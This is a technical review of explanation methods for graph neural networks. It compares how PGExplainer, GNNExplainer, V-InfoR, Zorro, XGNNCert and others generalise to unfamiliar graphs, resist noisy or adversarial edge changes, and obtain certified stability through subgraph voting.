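*Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (Chen, Amara and colleagues, 2023) points out that per-graph explainers, by design, must be run again for each new graph. This mainly takes extra time and doesn't make the next explanation bad. PGExplainer needs training only once, which took Chen and colleagues 12 to 29 seconds per dataset. But another trained explainer, which builds explanations edge by edge with reinforcement learning, took 55 minutes to train on a large set of digit images converted to graphs.

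GNNExplainer can reuse an explanation of one reference node by mapping it onto other nodes whose neighbourhoods have been aligned with the reference node's. Luo and colleagues argue that this may give poor explanations, because neither the choice of reference node nor the alignment is part of the optimisation.

### PGExplainer on unseen nodes and graphs

Luo and colleagues tested whether PGExplainer carries over to new instances (nodes or graphs) by training it on 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 30 instances. They used half of the remaining instances to tune its settings and the other half to test it. They scored the explanations by AUC, treating the edges of the planted motif or chemical group as the important ones. With more training instances, the AUC rose and its spread shrank, but PGExplainer did fairly well with only a handful.

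The handful of training instances is somewhat misleading, because tuning used far more. In BA-2motifs, which has 1,000 graphs, training on 30 leaves 485 for tuning. If tuning relied on the correct edges, a user would need hundreds of graphs labeled with them to repeat it, and real data rarely come with such labels.

The test instances were also very similar to the training instances. Four of the six datasets consist of a single graph, so an unseen instance is another node in the same graph. In Tree-Cycles, every planted ring has the same shape, and a test node can be in the same ring as a training node. The experiment shows that PGExplainer can recognise a motif it was trained on, but not how well it works on unfamiliar graphs.

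In a broader test, Chen and colleagues set aside 10 per cent of the graphs in each dataset and compared scores on seen and unseen graphs. On three datasets, the gap was generally smaller for trained explainers than for per-graph ones. The smaller gap may not mean that trained explainers carry over better, because a per-graph explainer has no training to carry over. If it does worse on unseen graphs, the likely causes are chance and the GNN, which was trained on the seen data.

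Their score also mixes the two kinds of error. It counts an explanation as faithful if the GNN classifies the whole graph and the explanation alone either both correctly or both incorrectly. Suppose the GNN mistakes a handwritten 3 for an 8 and classifies the explanation alone as a 5. Both answers are wrong, so the explanation gets the maximum score, although it does not reproduce the prediction.

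### Graphs from a different source

*Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct test under a real shift, using two datasets designed to differ between training and testing. In the first, a larger version of Cora, the test papers differed in their number of links or in their words. The second, Motif, contains artificial graphs made of a base and an attached motif, and either the type of base or the size of the graph changed.

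The paper also introduces OPEN, a trained explainer intended for such shifts. OPEN groups training graphs with similar structure or features into clusters and treats each cluster as a different environment. It then samples many subgraphs in each environment and learns to prefer those that the GNN gives the original label. To imitate unfamiliar data, it combines graphs with node representations from other environments.

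The table shows how often the GNN's label changed when the GNN received only the explanation, so lower is better. The share of edges in the explanation is in brackets.

| What changed | PGExplainer | OPEN | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, number of links | 50% (24%) | 33% (21%) | 14% (23%) |
| Cora, words | 59% (20%) | 27% (36%) | 12% (18%) |
| Motif, type of base | 20% (17%) | 19% (16%) | 17% (50%) |
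| Motif, size | 25% (15%) | 11% (10%) | 5% (48%) |

On Cora, PGExplainer did much worse than GNNExplainer with explanations of about the same size. On Motif, GNNExplainer kept about three times as many edges as PGExplainer, which makes it easier to preserve a label. OPEN's result for changed words has a similar problem, since OPEN kept nearly twice as many edges as PGExplainer.

In a second set of tests, the shift changed how a property such as size relates to the label. PGExplainer's failure rate was 54 to 55 per cent in three of the four cases. When the property was the type of base, its failure rate was 5 per cent, lower than OPEN's 8 per cent. A shift therefore does not affect every dataset equally, and an explainer designed for shifts does not always help.

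The comparison has no score for PGExplainer on unshifted data, so it doesn't show how much of the 50 per cent is due to the shift. GNNExplainer might lead on unshifted data too, because it fits its mask to the same graph and prediction on which the test then scores it. The missing score matters because explanations can change the label even without a shift. OPEN's did so in 23 per cent of cases on unshifted Motif graphs, slightly more than the 19 per cent with unfamiliar bases.

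A cleaner test would keep the GNN fixed and train two copies of PGExplainer, one on the old kind of graph and one on the new kind. The difference between their scores on other graphs of the new kind would be the loss due to the shift. The design of trained explainers makes it plausible that they do worse on unfamiliar graphs, but the effect will remain poorly measured until someone reports such a comparison.

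Zhang, Wang and colleagues list the per-graph explainers as "ideal performance" because these explainers learn nothing from earlier graphs, so a shift cannot affect them. Their explanations can still be poor. For Cora papers with a different number of links, the per-graph method KRCW changed the label in only 4 per cent of cases, but it kept 99 per cent of the edges. GradCAM kept less than 1 per cent of the edges and changed the label in 59 per cent of cases.

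There is less evidence for self-explaining models. The closest cases in this comparison are GMT-SAM, which comes from research on such models, and the attention weights that the GNN computes as part of its prediction. GMT-SAM's explanations changed the label in only 0.3 per cent of cases with unfamiliar bases but in 57 per cent for Cora papers with a different number of links, where it kept under 5 per cent of the edges. Explanations from the attention weights changed the label in 33 per cent of cases when the number of links changed and in 63 per cent when the words changed, but they kept 19 per cent of the edges in the first case and only 6 per cent in the second. These differences may reflect the size of the explanations as much as the shift.

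### Errors of the explainer and errors of the GNN

A shift can cause errors in the GNN as well as in the explainer. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention* (2024) finds that GNNs trained in the usual way pick up unstable relations between a node's surroundings and its label. For example, if most mutagenic molecules in the training data also contain chlorine, a GNN may learn to use chlorine to predict mutagenicity. It will then make mistakes on new molecules in which chlorine is harmless. An explainer that marks the chlorine correctly identifies what the GNN relies on, but its explanation doesn't match the ground truth.

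Zhang, Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the label for the explanation with the GNN's label for the whole graph, whether or not the GNN's label is correct. They argue that an explainer should also be faithful on data unlike the GNN's training data, because such data are common in use and explaining wrong predictions on them can help people improve the GNN. This seems right for anyone who uses a model on new molecules, where explanations are most needed.

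Their test has a different weakness, because an explanation on its own is also a graph unfamiliar to the GNN. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) compared explanations with whole graphs by statistics such as the number of edges per node and how tightly neighbours are connected. Even ground-truth explanations usually differed a lot from the whole graphs. A GNN may therefore give the wrong label to a correct explanation, and on shifted data this problem adds to the effect of the shift.

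That paper's explainer, ProxyExplainer, deals with this by generating a substitute graph that resembles the training data. In the tests on Cora with changed links or words, ProxyExplainer's explanations changed the label in 56 and 63 per cent of cases, slightly more often than PGExplainer's. This is weak evidence against ProxyExplainer, because the tests gave the GNN the explanation alone, which is the situation ProxyExplainer is designed to avoid.

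### Looking for patterns that hold across graphs

An explainer can be accurate on every graph and still leave a user unable to predict what the GNN will do next. Model-level methods address this by looking for patterns that account for a whole class. PAGE, from Shin, Kim and Shin (2022), in *PAGE*, looks for such patterns in real graphs:

1. Take the training graphs that the GNN assigns to a class, and cluster them by their graph representations.
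2. Pick the few graphs nearest the centre of each cluster, usually three.
3. Find nodes that match across these graphs, and extend the match step by step to neighbouring nodes.
4. Give the resulting subgraphs to the GNN and keep the one with the highest probability for the class. This subgraph is the prototype.

For three nodes with representations $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, the basic matching score is

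$$s(v_1, v_2, v_3) = \sum_d v_{1d}\, v_{2d}\, v_{3d}$$

where $d$ runs over the entries of the representations. Nodes with representations (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) score 0.9. If the last one is (0, 1) instead, the score is 0.

Clustering helps because one class can have several patterns. In one dataset, a graph belongs to the positive class if it contains either one or two houses. The GNN's representations of these two groups formed separate clusters, and PAGE returned a prototype for each. For mutagenic molecules, it returned both carbon rings and NO₂ groups. However, a pattern shared by typical members of a class may not distinguish that class from others. Shin and colleagues count the carbon ring as correct, but Luo and colleagues had rejected it because rings also occur in harmless molecules.

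PAGE matched the expected patterns better than XGNN on all five datasets with known answers. The overlap between prototype and correct answer, computed much like Jaccard similarity, ranged from 0.33 to 0.91 for PAGE and from 0.23 to 0.69 for XGNN. Shin and colleagues also report that PAGE is more consistent across GNNs of different sizes on five of six datasets. However, they measure consistency by how much the GNN's probability for the prototype varies, so two completely different prototypes with the same probability count as perfectly consistent. XGNN did better on the sixth dataset mainly because nearly all of its probabilities were close to zero.

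GNNInterpreter, introduced by Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, generates a new graph for each class instead of searching for one in the data. It adjusts the probability of every possible edge, and the node and edge features, to maximise

$$\phi_c(G) + \mu \cos\left(\psi(G), \bar{\psi}_c\right)$$

Here $\phi_c$ is the GNN's score for class $c$ before softmax, $\psi(G)$ is the GNN's representation of the generated graph, and $\bar{\psi}_c$ is the average representation of the training graphs in that class. The second term keeps the generated graph similar to real ones. Without it, the graph for "mutagenic" got a much higher score but contained no NO₂ group. If a class has two separate clusters, its average may resemble neither. PAGE avoids this problem by treating the clusters separately.

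Wang and Shen give the clearest example of a local explanation that would mislead about other graphs. They trained a GNN that recognised several motifs, including House-X, with 99.6 per cent accuracy. GNNInterpreter then generated a graph that the GNN classified as House-X with probability 1, but the graph did not contain the exact motif. From this graph, Wang and Shen guessed that the GNN's prediction depends only on how many neighbours of other colours certain nodes have. They built eight different motifs that meet this condition and attached each one to the same 5,000 base graphs.

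For each false motif, the GNN labeled between 2,749 and 4,403 of the 5,000 graphs as House-X, compared with 4,990 for the true motif. A local explainer that marks the House-X motif in an ordinary test graph would look correct. A user might then conclude that the GNN needs this motif, but that would be wrong for about two thirds of the graphs with a false motif. The guessed rule is also incomplete, because the GNN rejected the other third.

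Patterns for a whole class are of little use for explaining a single prediction. GNNInterpreter's graph for "mutagenic" contains five NO₂ groups, so a chemist cannot learn from it whether the one group in a particular molecule was enough for the prediction. A prototype also does not mark any edges in that molecule. If a class has more patterns than PAGE has clusters (two in its experiments), some predictions will fit none of the prototypes.

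### Testing a pattern by training with it

Another way to check whether a pattern holds across graphs is to see if it helps a new GNN. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, take the most common connected pattern in an explainer's output and find every copy of it in the graphs of the positive class. They then train a new GNN with a penalty for reacting to nodes outside the pattern, and test it on graphs that differ from the training graphs in, for example, molecular weight or the number of motifs. The Explanation-Generalization Score is the percentage by which its accuracy on these graphs exceeds that of a GNN trained without the penalty. For example, if accuracy is 66 per cent with the penalty and 60 per cent without it, the score is 10.

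With the correct patterns and one GNN design, the main results were positive for every shift, from 0.01 to 10.6. On mutagenic molecules grouped by weight, most of the eight explainers also had positive scores, but scored well below the correct patterns. On artificial graphs with planted triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero because their most common pattern was three nodes in a row. That pattern occurs nearly everywhere, so it left no nodes to penalise.

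The explainers' positive scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Each GNN was trained on one group of graphs and tested on three others, and the paper reports the best of the three results. If a useless pattern were equally likely to help or harm, the best of three independent results would still be positive seven times in eight. Negative scores are stronger evidence, because they mean the pattern did harm in all three groups. The gradient method Input×Gradient got negative scores for two of the four weight groups.

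The test measures whether a pattern helps predict the true label, not how well an explainer works on shifted graphs. If a GNN is flawed, a faithful explanation of it may highlight a pattern that doesn't help predict the true label.

### Global explanations can be unstable too

A global explanation does not rely on a single graph, but it can still change when the model is retrained. *GRAFT*, from May 2026, ranks node features by importance for each class. It picks ten nodes of the class whose representations are as different as possible, measures the influence of each feature on these nodes with Integrated Gradients, and averages the results. The 20 features with the highest averages form the explanation.

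*GRAFT* compares these lists across five seeds, which change both the GNN's starting weights and the split of the data. The Jaccard similarity of 0.11 is an example from its discussion, and the full results go as low as 0.04, which means two lists share only one or two of their 20 features. A graph convolutional network on Cora scores 0.90, or about 19 shared features.

The perfect score of 1.00 comes from a GNN design called GIN on Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages in five classes. The list of 20 selected features was the same every time, but those features were not enough to classify the pages accurately. With only these features, the GNN's accuracy was 20 per cent, the same as if it had always chosen one class.

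When the GNN stays fixed, *GRAFT* gives the same list every time because it always picks the same ten nodes. The lists changed a lot when the ten nodes were picked at random. The average $J$ between lists was 0.19 on Cora, or about six shared features out of 20, and 0.12 on CiteSeer, another citation network. These figures come from a single trained GNN per dataset and a simpler gradient method, but they are direct evidence that features important for some members of a class may not matter for others. Anyone who generalises from ten local explanations faces the same problem.

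A strong signal can still show up reliably in explanations. *GRAFT* added an artificial feature that matched membership of one class for 95 per cent of nodes, and retrained the GNN. The feature ranked among the top three for that class in all 11 combinations of dataset and GNN design, although counting the most frequent features would have found it too. It ranked third for a graph convolutional network on Squirrel, which had the lowest agreement between seeds.

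## Explainers designed to resist noise, without guarantees

Researchers have designed several explainers to give stable explanations when a graph contains wrong or irrelevant edges. Most learn from many graphs, so noise in any one graph should have little influence. In tests with random noise, they usually do better than GNNExplainer and often better than PGExplainer. Changes chosen to alter the explanation are a harder test. Among these explainers, only V-InfoR has published figures for that test, and it did badly.

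### RCExplainer: boundaries shared by many graphs

In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021) argue that earlier explainers produce unstable explanations because they fit each one to a single graph. GNNExplainer, for example, may include a stray edge in its explanation if that edge slightly raises the probability of the label. Their method, RCExplainer, instead uses the boundaries where the GNN switches from one class to another, which are the same for every graph.

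In graph classification, the last layers of the GNN turn the graph's pooled embedding into class probabilities. If these layers use ReLU or another piecewise linear activation, the boundaries between classes are made of flat pieces. RCExplainer collects these pieces.

1. Sample training graphs, enough to get 50 boundaries per class. For each graph, compute the top class's lead over the runner-up, and the gradient of that lead at the graph's embedding. Together they define a function $\mathcal{B}(x) = w^\top x + b$, which is zero on the boundary and has opposite signs on its two sides.
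2. For each class, add boundaries one at a time to enclose a region with many graphs of that class and few others. A boundary that excludes 40 graphs of other classes at the cost of 2 from the class comes before one that excludes 50 at the cost of 10.
3. Set aside the graphs in this region and repeat until every graph of the class has a region.

A small neural network then scores each edge from the representations of its two end nodes, as in PGExplainer. Its training compares the original graph $G$ with two faded copies. In $G_S$, each edge has its score as its weight, and in $G_R$ it has one minus its score, so $G_R$ is roughly what remains without the explanation. The two main parts of the loss are

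$$\mathcal{L}_{same} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\left(-\mathcal{B}_i(G)\,\mathcal{B}_i(G_S)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{opp} = \min_i \, \sigma\left(\mathcal{B}_i(G)\,\mathcal{B}_i(G_R)\right)$$

where $i$ runs over the $n$ boundaries of the graph's region. $\mathcal{L}_{same}$ is low when the explanation alone stays on the same side of every boundary as the whole graph. $\mathcal{L}_{opp}$ is low when the remainder crosses at least one boundary. Further penalties favour few edges and scores near 0 or 1.

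Suppose a region has the boundaries $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, and a graph has the embedding (3, 2). Its values of $\mathcal{B}$ are 2 and 1. If removing some edges moves the embedding to (2, 1.5), it stays inside the region and $\mathcal{L}_{opp}$ is 0.62. If removing other edges instead moves it to (0.5, 1.8), it crosses the first boundary and $\mathcal{L}_{opp}$ falls to 0.27, so training favours this second set of edges as the explanation.

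Noise in one graph cannot move the boundaries and has little effect on a network trained on thousands of graphs. But the network takes as input the representations of the graph it is explaining, and an added edge changes those. Bajaj and colleagues include stability in their definition of the problem, but the loss has no term for it. They expect stability to follow from the shared boundaries, and only a test can show whether it does.

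The method is limited to GNNs with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU and MaxOut. With a smooth activation, the boundaries are curved, and $\mathcal{B}$ is only a flat approximation of them near the sampled graph.

### RCExplainer under random noise

Bajaj and colleagues added noise to node features, randomly added or deleted edges, and kept only the altered graphs whose predictions stayed the same. They treated the top eight edges of the original explanation as correct and computed the AUC of the new explanation's edge scores against them. RCExplainer had the highest AUC on all three datasets, BA-2motifs, Mutagenicity and NCI1. PGExplainer was about as good on Mutagenicity, where many molecules share structures such as carbon rings, but much worse on the other two. GNNExplainer did worst on most datasets, and its AUC was well below 1 even without noise because its explanations differ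 between runs.

The comparison included a version of RCExplainer with the same network but a loss based on class probabilities instead of boundaries. The full version did much better on BA-2motifs and NCI1, which is good evidence that the boundaries contribute to stability. RCExplainer doesn't seem to achieve stability by ignoring its input, since in separate tests on four synthetic node-classification datasets it found the planted motifs with an AUC of at least 0.993.

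A high AUC can still hide large changes in the explanation a user sees. Suppose a molecule has 31 bonds and, after noise is added, four of the original top eight edges still rank first to fourth, while the other four fall to ninth to twelfth. Half of the explanation has changed, but the AUC is still 0.91. Kosan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the selected edges, and they also found RCExplainer among the most stable explainers under random edge noise.

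### V-InfoR: a learned representation and a flexible size limit

In *V-InfoR*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023) distinguish minor corruption of a graph, which leaves the prediction unchanged, from severe corruption, which changes it. They want an explainer to ignore minor corruption but to include the corrupted edges after severe corruption, because those edges are part of the reason for the new label.

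To filter out minor corruption, V-InfoR trains a variational autoencoder to produce node representations instead of using the GNN's own. A variational autoencoder is a model that compresses data into a probability distribution and reconstructs the data from samples of it. For each node, the encoder outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and V-InfoR samples the node's representation from that distribution. The decoder then reconstructs the edges from these representations. Wang and colleagues expect the distribution to capture what all the graphs have in common and leave out noise specific to any one graph.

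This is plausible, but nothing in the loss enforces it. The encoder takes the corrupted graph as input, and the reconstruction term trains it to reproduce the corrupted edges too. No term requires a clean graph and its noisy copy to have similar representations.

V-InfoR then scores edges with the same random formula as PGExplainer. Wang and colleagues argue that severe corruption can have any size and can be scattered over the graph, so they replace limits on size and connectivity with a limit on information. The loss for a graph is

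$$-\log P(\hat{y} \mid G_S) + \beta \sum_e \left( p_e \ln\frac{p_e}{\pi} + (1-p_e) \ln\frac{1-p_e}{1-\pi} \right)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the GNN's prediction, $p_e$ is the probability of keeping edge $e$, and $\pi$ is a default probability set in advance. With $\pi = 0.3$, an edge costs nothing if $p_e$ stays at 0.3, 0.36 if V-InfoR certainly drops it, and 1.20 if V-InfoR certainly keeps it. An edge that helps the prediction enough can therefore stay in the explanation however many others do, and scattered edges cost no more than connected ones. But the choice of $\pi$ still expresses a preference about size, and Wang and colleagues found no general rule for setting it.

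### V-InfoR's tests

Wang and colleagues first tested six earlier explainers on BA-3Motifs, a set of artificial graphs that each contain a house, a cycle or a grid. For minor corruption, they randomly flipped 20 per cent of the edges and kept only the graphs whose prediction did not change. For severe corruption, they altered up to 10 per cent of the edges with GRABNEL, an attack that searches for edge changes that make a GNN mislabel a graph. The explanation score fell by 31 per cent on average under minor corruption and 41 per cent under severe corruption.

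The score is the harmonic mean, $2P_SP_N/(P_S+P_N)$, of two fractions. $P_S$ is the share of graphs for which the GNN makes the same prediction from the explanation alone, and $P_N$ is the share for which removing the explanation changes the prediction. The score is high only if both fractions are high. It doesn't measure how many explanatory edges changed.

V-InfoR scored highest of the seven explainers on all four datasets with 20 per cent random flips, beating the runner-up by between 9 and 29 per cent. But it also scored highest on clean graphs, so the fall from its clean score is better evidence of robustness than its lead under noise. The table shows this fall for V-InfoR, two familiar explainers, and whichever of the six earlier explainers fell least. Ogbg-molhiv contains molecules labeled by whether they inhibit HIV, and Ogbg-ppa contains networks of proteins.

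| Corruption | Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | Smallest fall among the six | V-InfoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random flips | BA-3Motifs | 0.136 | 0.140 | 0.113 | 0.153 |
| 20% random flips | Mutag | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.279 | 0.240 |
| 20% random flips | Ogbg-molhiv | 0.106 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| 20% random flips | Ogbg-ppa | 0.084 | 0.207 | 0.064 | 0.033 |
| 10% GRABNEL | BA-3Motifs | 0.135 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.128 |
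| 10% GRABNEL | Mutag | 0.059 | 0.004 | 0.003 | −0.015 |

Under random flips, V-InfoR has a clear advantage on Ogbg-ppa and Mutag but a negligible one on Ogbg-molhiv. On BA-3Motifs, the scores of three earlier explainers fell less than V-InfoR's under the same flips. Even on Mutag, V-InfoR's score fell from about 0.53 to 0.29. Flipping 20 per cent of the edges changes about six of a molecule's 31 bonds, which is a lot for noise. These larger tests also included graphs whose prediction changed.

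Surprisingly, GRABNEL, a deliberate attack, lowered the Mutag scores much less than random flips did. $P_N$ for V-InfoR was 0.43 after GRABNEL and 0.17 after random flips. This is probably because GRABNEL stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the prediction close to the GNN's decision boundary, where removing a few edges can easily change the label again. The score therefore depends partly on how close the prediction is to that boundary, and a small drop doesn't prove that the explanation was stable.

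Wang and colleagues also removed each part of V-InfoR in turn. The score dropped both times, but it dropped more without the information limit than without the autoencoder, which is designed to filter out minor noise.

### Zorro: explanations that survive random features

*ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) builds in a different kind of stability by searching for explanations that preserve the prediction whatever the other features are. Suppose a GNN labels a node positive when the features of four nodes add up to at least 0. A node with feature 1 is a sufficient explanation when the other three features are set to 0, but not when one of them is −2.

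Zorro's objective, called RDT-Fidelity, is the probability $p$ that the GNN predicts the same label when the selected features stay fixed and all others take random values from the dataset. It starts from an empty explanation and repeatedly adds the node or feature that raises $p$ most, using 100 random samples for each estimate. It stops when $p$ reaches a chosen threshold.

On three citation networks and four GNN designs, Zorro with a threshold of 0.98 reached a $p$ of 0.96 to 0.97, while GNNExplainer reached 0.51 to 0.73. The difference arises partly because Zorro optimises $p$ and GNNExplainer does not, but it also reveals a weakness in GNNExplainer's explanations. For one GNN on Cora, they preserved the label for 95 per cent of nodes when the other features were set to 0, but their $p$ was only 0.66.

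Funke and colleagues define stability as $1/(1+p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that the label stays the same. They use $p(1-p)$ because it is the variance of that outcome. Stability is never below 0.8, and it is 1 even for an explanation that never preserves the label ($p=0$), so $p$ itself is more informative.

Zorro's stability means that an explanation remains sufficient when other features change, not that Zorro would select the same explanation again. With 100 samples, an estimate of $p$ near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.04, so two nearly equal candidates can easily change order between runs. Zorro also randomizes only the node features and keeps the edges fixed.

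One variant of Zorro addresses near-ties. After finding an explanation, it sets those nodes or features aside and searches the rest for another, repeating until no further explanation reaches the threshold. A user who receives all of them can see that the prediction has several sufficient reasons, so a switch from one to another is less misleading.

### Newer designs

Lu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Heterogeneous Graph Explanations under Structural Perturbations*, extend V-InfoR's approach to graphs with several types of nodes and edges, such as authors, papers and the links between them. They analyse how different GNN designs for such graphs amplify noise as information passes between nodes. Their explainer, RoHeX, combines a variational model trained to remove noise with an information limit that accounts for relation types. They report that RoHeX consistently beat earlier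 explainers in fidelity and in robustness to altered edges on several real datasets.

*HiSE* (2026) presents another explainer for such graphs and tests it with noise in the features instead of the edges. The test counts how many meaningless features appear among an explainer's top 10 or 20. HiSE selected the fewest in most settings, while GNNExplainer often selected more than random choice would. Selecting a meaningless feature is an error only if the GNN does not use it.

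*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses "robust" in a different sense. Explainers such as GNNExplainer run the GNN on graphs with reduced edge weights, where its output can be unreliable because it was trained only on unmodified graphs. The proposed method, STORE, trains a second GNN on both kinds of graph and explains that one instead. With STORE, PGExplainer's average AUC on MUTAG rose from 0.53 to 0.77, and the standard deviation over ten seeds fell from 0.27 to 0.19. Explanation accuracy therefore varied less between training runs, but none of the experiments altered the input graph's edges before running the explainer. The second GNN also gave a fifth of the MUTAG molecules a different label from the original GNN, so its explanations may not apply to the original.

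Chen, Ni and colleagues argue theoretically that both GNNs share the same explanations, but their argument assumes stability, meaning that an explanation stays the same in any larger or altered graph that still contains it. This assumption cannot hold when two motifs are each sufficient to explain the label. Suppose nitro group A explains the label of a molecule that contains only A, and nitro group B explains the label of a molecule that contains only B. By the assumption, the explanation for a molecule with both groups would have to be A alone and also B alone.

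### V-InfoR under two chosen changes

*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* tested V-InfoR with the attack by Li and colleagues, which searches for changes that alter the explanation but not the prediction. The attack could change two edges outside the explanation. The table shows the share of V-InfoR's explanatory edges that changed. The first three datasets contain artificial graphs with a planted motif, and the other two contain molecules.

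| Dataset | Changed edges |
|---|---|
| House | 48% |
| Wheel | 65% |
| Diamond | 73% |
| Fluoride and carbonyl groups | 63% |
| Benzene rings | 84% |

In the same test, at most 7 per cent of the edges changed for XGNNCert, the paper's proposed explainer. V-InfoR's good results against GRABNEL did not reveal this failure because GRABNEL is designed to change the label, not the explanation.

Some of the change may have other causes. V-InfoR draws node representations at random, so its explanations might also differ between runs on the same graph, and the comparison doesn't include such a rerun. The two added edges can also enter the explanation themselves. The house has five explanatory edges, so replacing two of them could account for 40 of the 48 per cent. For benzene, an explanation the size of one ring has six edges, so replacing two could account for only about 33 of the 84 per cent.

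Even so, the results give no sign that V-InfoR protects against this attack. The attack had changed 65 per cent of PGExplainer's edges on MUTAG, and PGExplainer has no defence. The paper also calls RCExplainer ineffective against the attack, but the comparison it cites has figures only for V-InfoR, so RCExplainer's resistance to deliberately chosen changes is much less certain.

### Random noise and the worst case

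An explainer can pass a test of random changes and still fail badly in the worst case. There are roughly 92,000 ways to change two edges of a 30-atom molecule without touching a five-edge explanation. Suppose 20 of them would replace the whole explanation and the rest would leave it unchanged. A test of 1,000 random choices would have an 80 per cent chance of missing all 20 and making the explainer look perfectly stable, although an attacker needs to find only one.

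Random changes also tend to cancel out. Suppose an explanatory edge scores 0.25 more than the best edge outside the explanation, and each randomly added or deleted edge is equally likely to widen or narrow this gap by 0.05. Ten random changes reverse the ranking only if at least eight of them narrow the gap, which has a probability of about 5 per cent. An attacker who picks only changes that narrow the gap needs six. Learning from many graphs can make the effect of each change smaller, but an attacker can still choose changes that all narrow the gap.

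A defence that survives one attack may still fail against a better one. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* points out that this has often happened to defences for other kinds of models. Checking every altered graph could rule this out when a small molecule has only two changes, but exactly five changes give about 120 billion graphs, far too many to check.

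## Guaranteed stability by voting over subgraphs

A certificate gives a number of edge changes for a particular graph, with a proof that no combination of changes up to that number can alter the output by more than a stated amount. This avoids checking the altered graphs one by one. A successful attack shows that the output cannot be certified for as many changes as the attack used. If a certificate covers three changes and an attack succeeds with five, it remains unknown whether four changes could alter the output by more than the stated amount.

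Many certificates hold only with high probability. They usually rely on randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer. The method then derives a distance from the input within which this answer stays the same, with a chosen level of confidence (*Certified Circuits*, 2026). *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) uses it to certify the importance of single pixels in explanations of image classifiers. For graphs, one method instead counts votes over subgraphs and gives a guarantee with no probability of error.

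### Why a certificate for the label is not enough

Researchers first used voting to certify graph labels, as in *GNNCert* (Xia et al., 2024). GNNCert assigns each edge to one of $T$ groups with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns text into a number with no obvious pattern. The GNN predicts a label from each group's edges separately, and the most common label wins. Each edge belongs to only one group, so changing it can alter only one vote. A label that wins by a wide margin therefore stays the same even if several edges change.

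Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, extended this to added or deleted nodes and altered node features. One version of their method splits each edge into two directed edges and groups these by starting node. A fake account then alters only one vote, even if it links to a thousand other accounts. In their tests, the method labelled about 60 per cent of graphs correctly, and those labels provably stayed the same under any ten changes.

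A certificate for the label does not protect the explanation. In the earlier example with two nearly tied motifs, the label's certificate would have held while the explanation switched from one motif to the other. Because an explanation is a set of edges, it can also change in part, and an edge added to the graph can become part of it. A certificate for explanations therefore has to guarantee how many of the original edges remain.

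XGNNCert, from *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, gives such a certificate for graph classification. For an explanation with $k$ edges, it computes a certified perturbation size $M$ for each $\lambda$ from 1 to $k$. After any $M$ edge changes, the label stays the same and at least $\lambda$ of the $k$ edges remain in the explanation. A smaller $\lambda$ allows a larger $M$. The guarantee includes the label because even an unchanged explanation would be of little use if the label were wrong.

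### How XGNNCert builds and counts its votes

XGNNCert wraps around an ordinary GNN and an ordinary explainer, such as PGExplainer.

1. Assign every pair of nodes to one of $T$ groups, whether or not an edge joins them. The hash function takes the two node numbers as its input, so the group does not depend on the graph's edges. The default is $T = 70$.
2. Build one subgraph per group. It contains the graph's actual edges in that group, plus filler: every pair of nodes from about 30 per cent of the other groups, including pairs that have no edge in the graph.
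3. Let the GNN label each subgraph. The most common label is the prediction.
4. Run the explainer on each subgraph that voted for this label, and give one vote to each edge in the top 30 per cent of its scores. The $k$ edges of the original graph with the most votes are the explanation.

Without the filler, each edge would appear in only one subgraph and could get only one vote, so no edge could lead another by more than one vote, and a single change could reverse that lead.

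The filler also doesn't make a change affect more subgraphs. Suppose someone adds an edge between nodes 2 and 9, and this pair belongs to group 17. Subgraph 17 gains an edge. About 21 other subgraphs use group 17 as filler, but they don't change, because filler includes every pair in a group and so already contains this one. Deleting the edge also changes only subgraph 17. Therefore $M$ changes alter at most $M$ subgraphs, and fewer if some of the changed pairs belong to the same group.

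This argument requires the filler to be the same before and after the change. XGNNCert picks the filler groups at random, so an implementation has to draw them once and reuse them. The nodes must also stay the same, because a new atom would add pairs to the filler of many subgraphs, and a changed node feature would appear in every subgraph. The certificate covers neither change.

### Why each change can close a gap by two votes

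Suppose 48 of the 70 subgraphs vote for one label and 22 for another. Changing an edge can switch one subgraph's vote from the first label to the second, which reduces the gap of 26 by two. After 13 changes, the worst case is a tie at 35. XGNNCert breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered label, so the first label still wins after 13 changes if it has the lower number, and after 12 if it does not.

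The count for edges works similarly, but first requires identifying which two edges to compare. Suppose the explanation contains $k = 5$ edges and at least $\lambda = 3$ of them must remain. Fewer than three can remain only if at least three outside edges enter the explanation. The third-strongest outside edge would then have to overtake one of the three strongest original edges. If it cannot overtake the weakest of those three, at least three original edges remain.

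Suppose that the third-ranked edge has 20 votes and this outsider has 7. One altered subgraph can again take a vote from the third-ranked edge and give one to the outsider. In the worst case, the count is 14 to 13 after six changes and 13 to 14 after seven, so the explanation tolerates six. This number depends only on the gap between the two counts, so the explanation would also tolerate six changes if the votes were 40 and 27. The label tolerates at least 12 changes, so XGNNCert certifies the smaller number, six.

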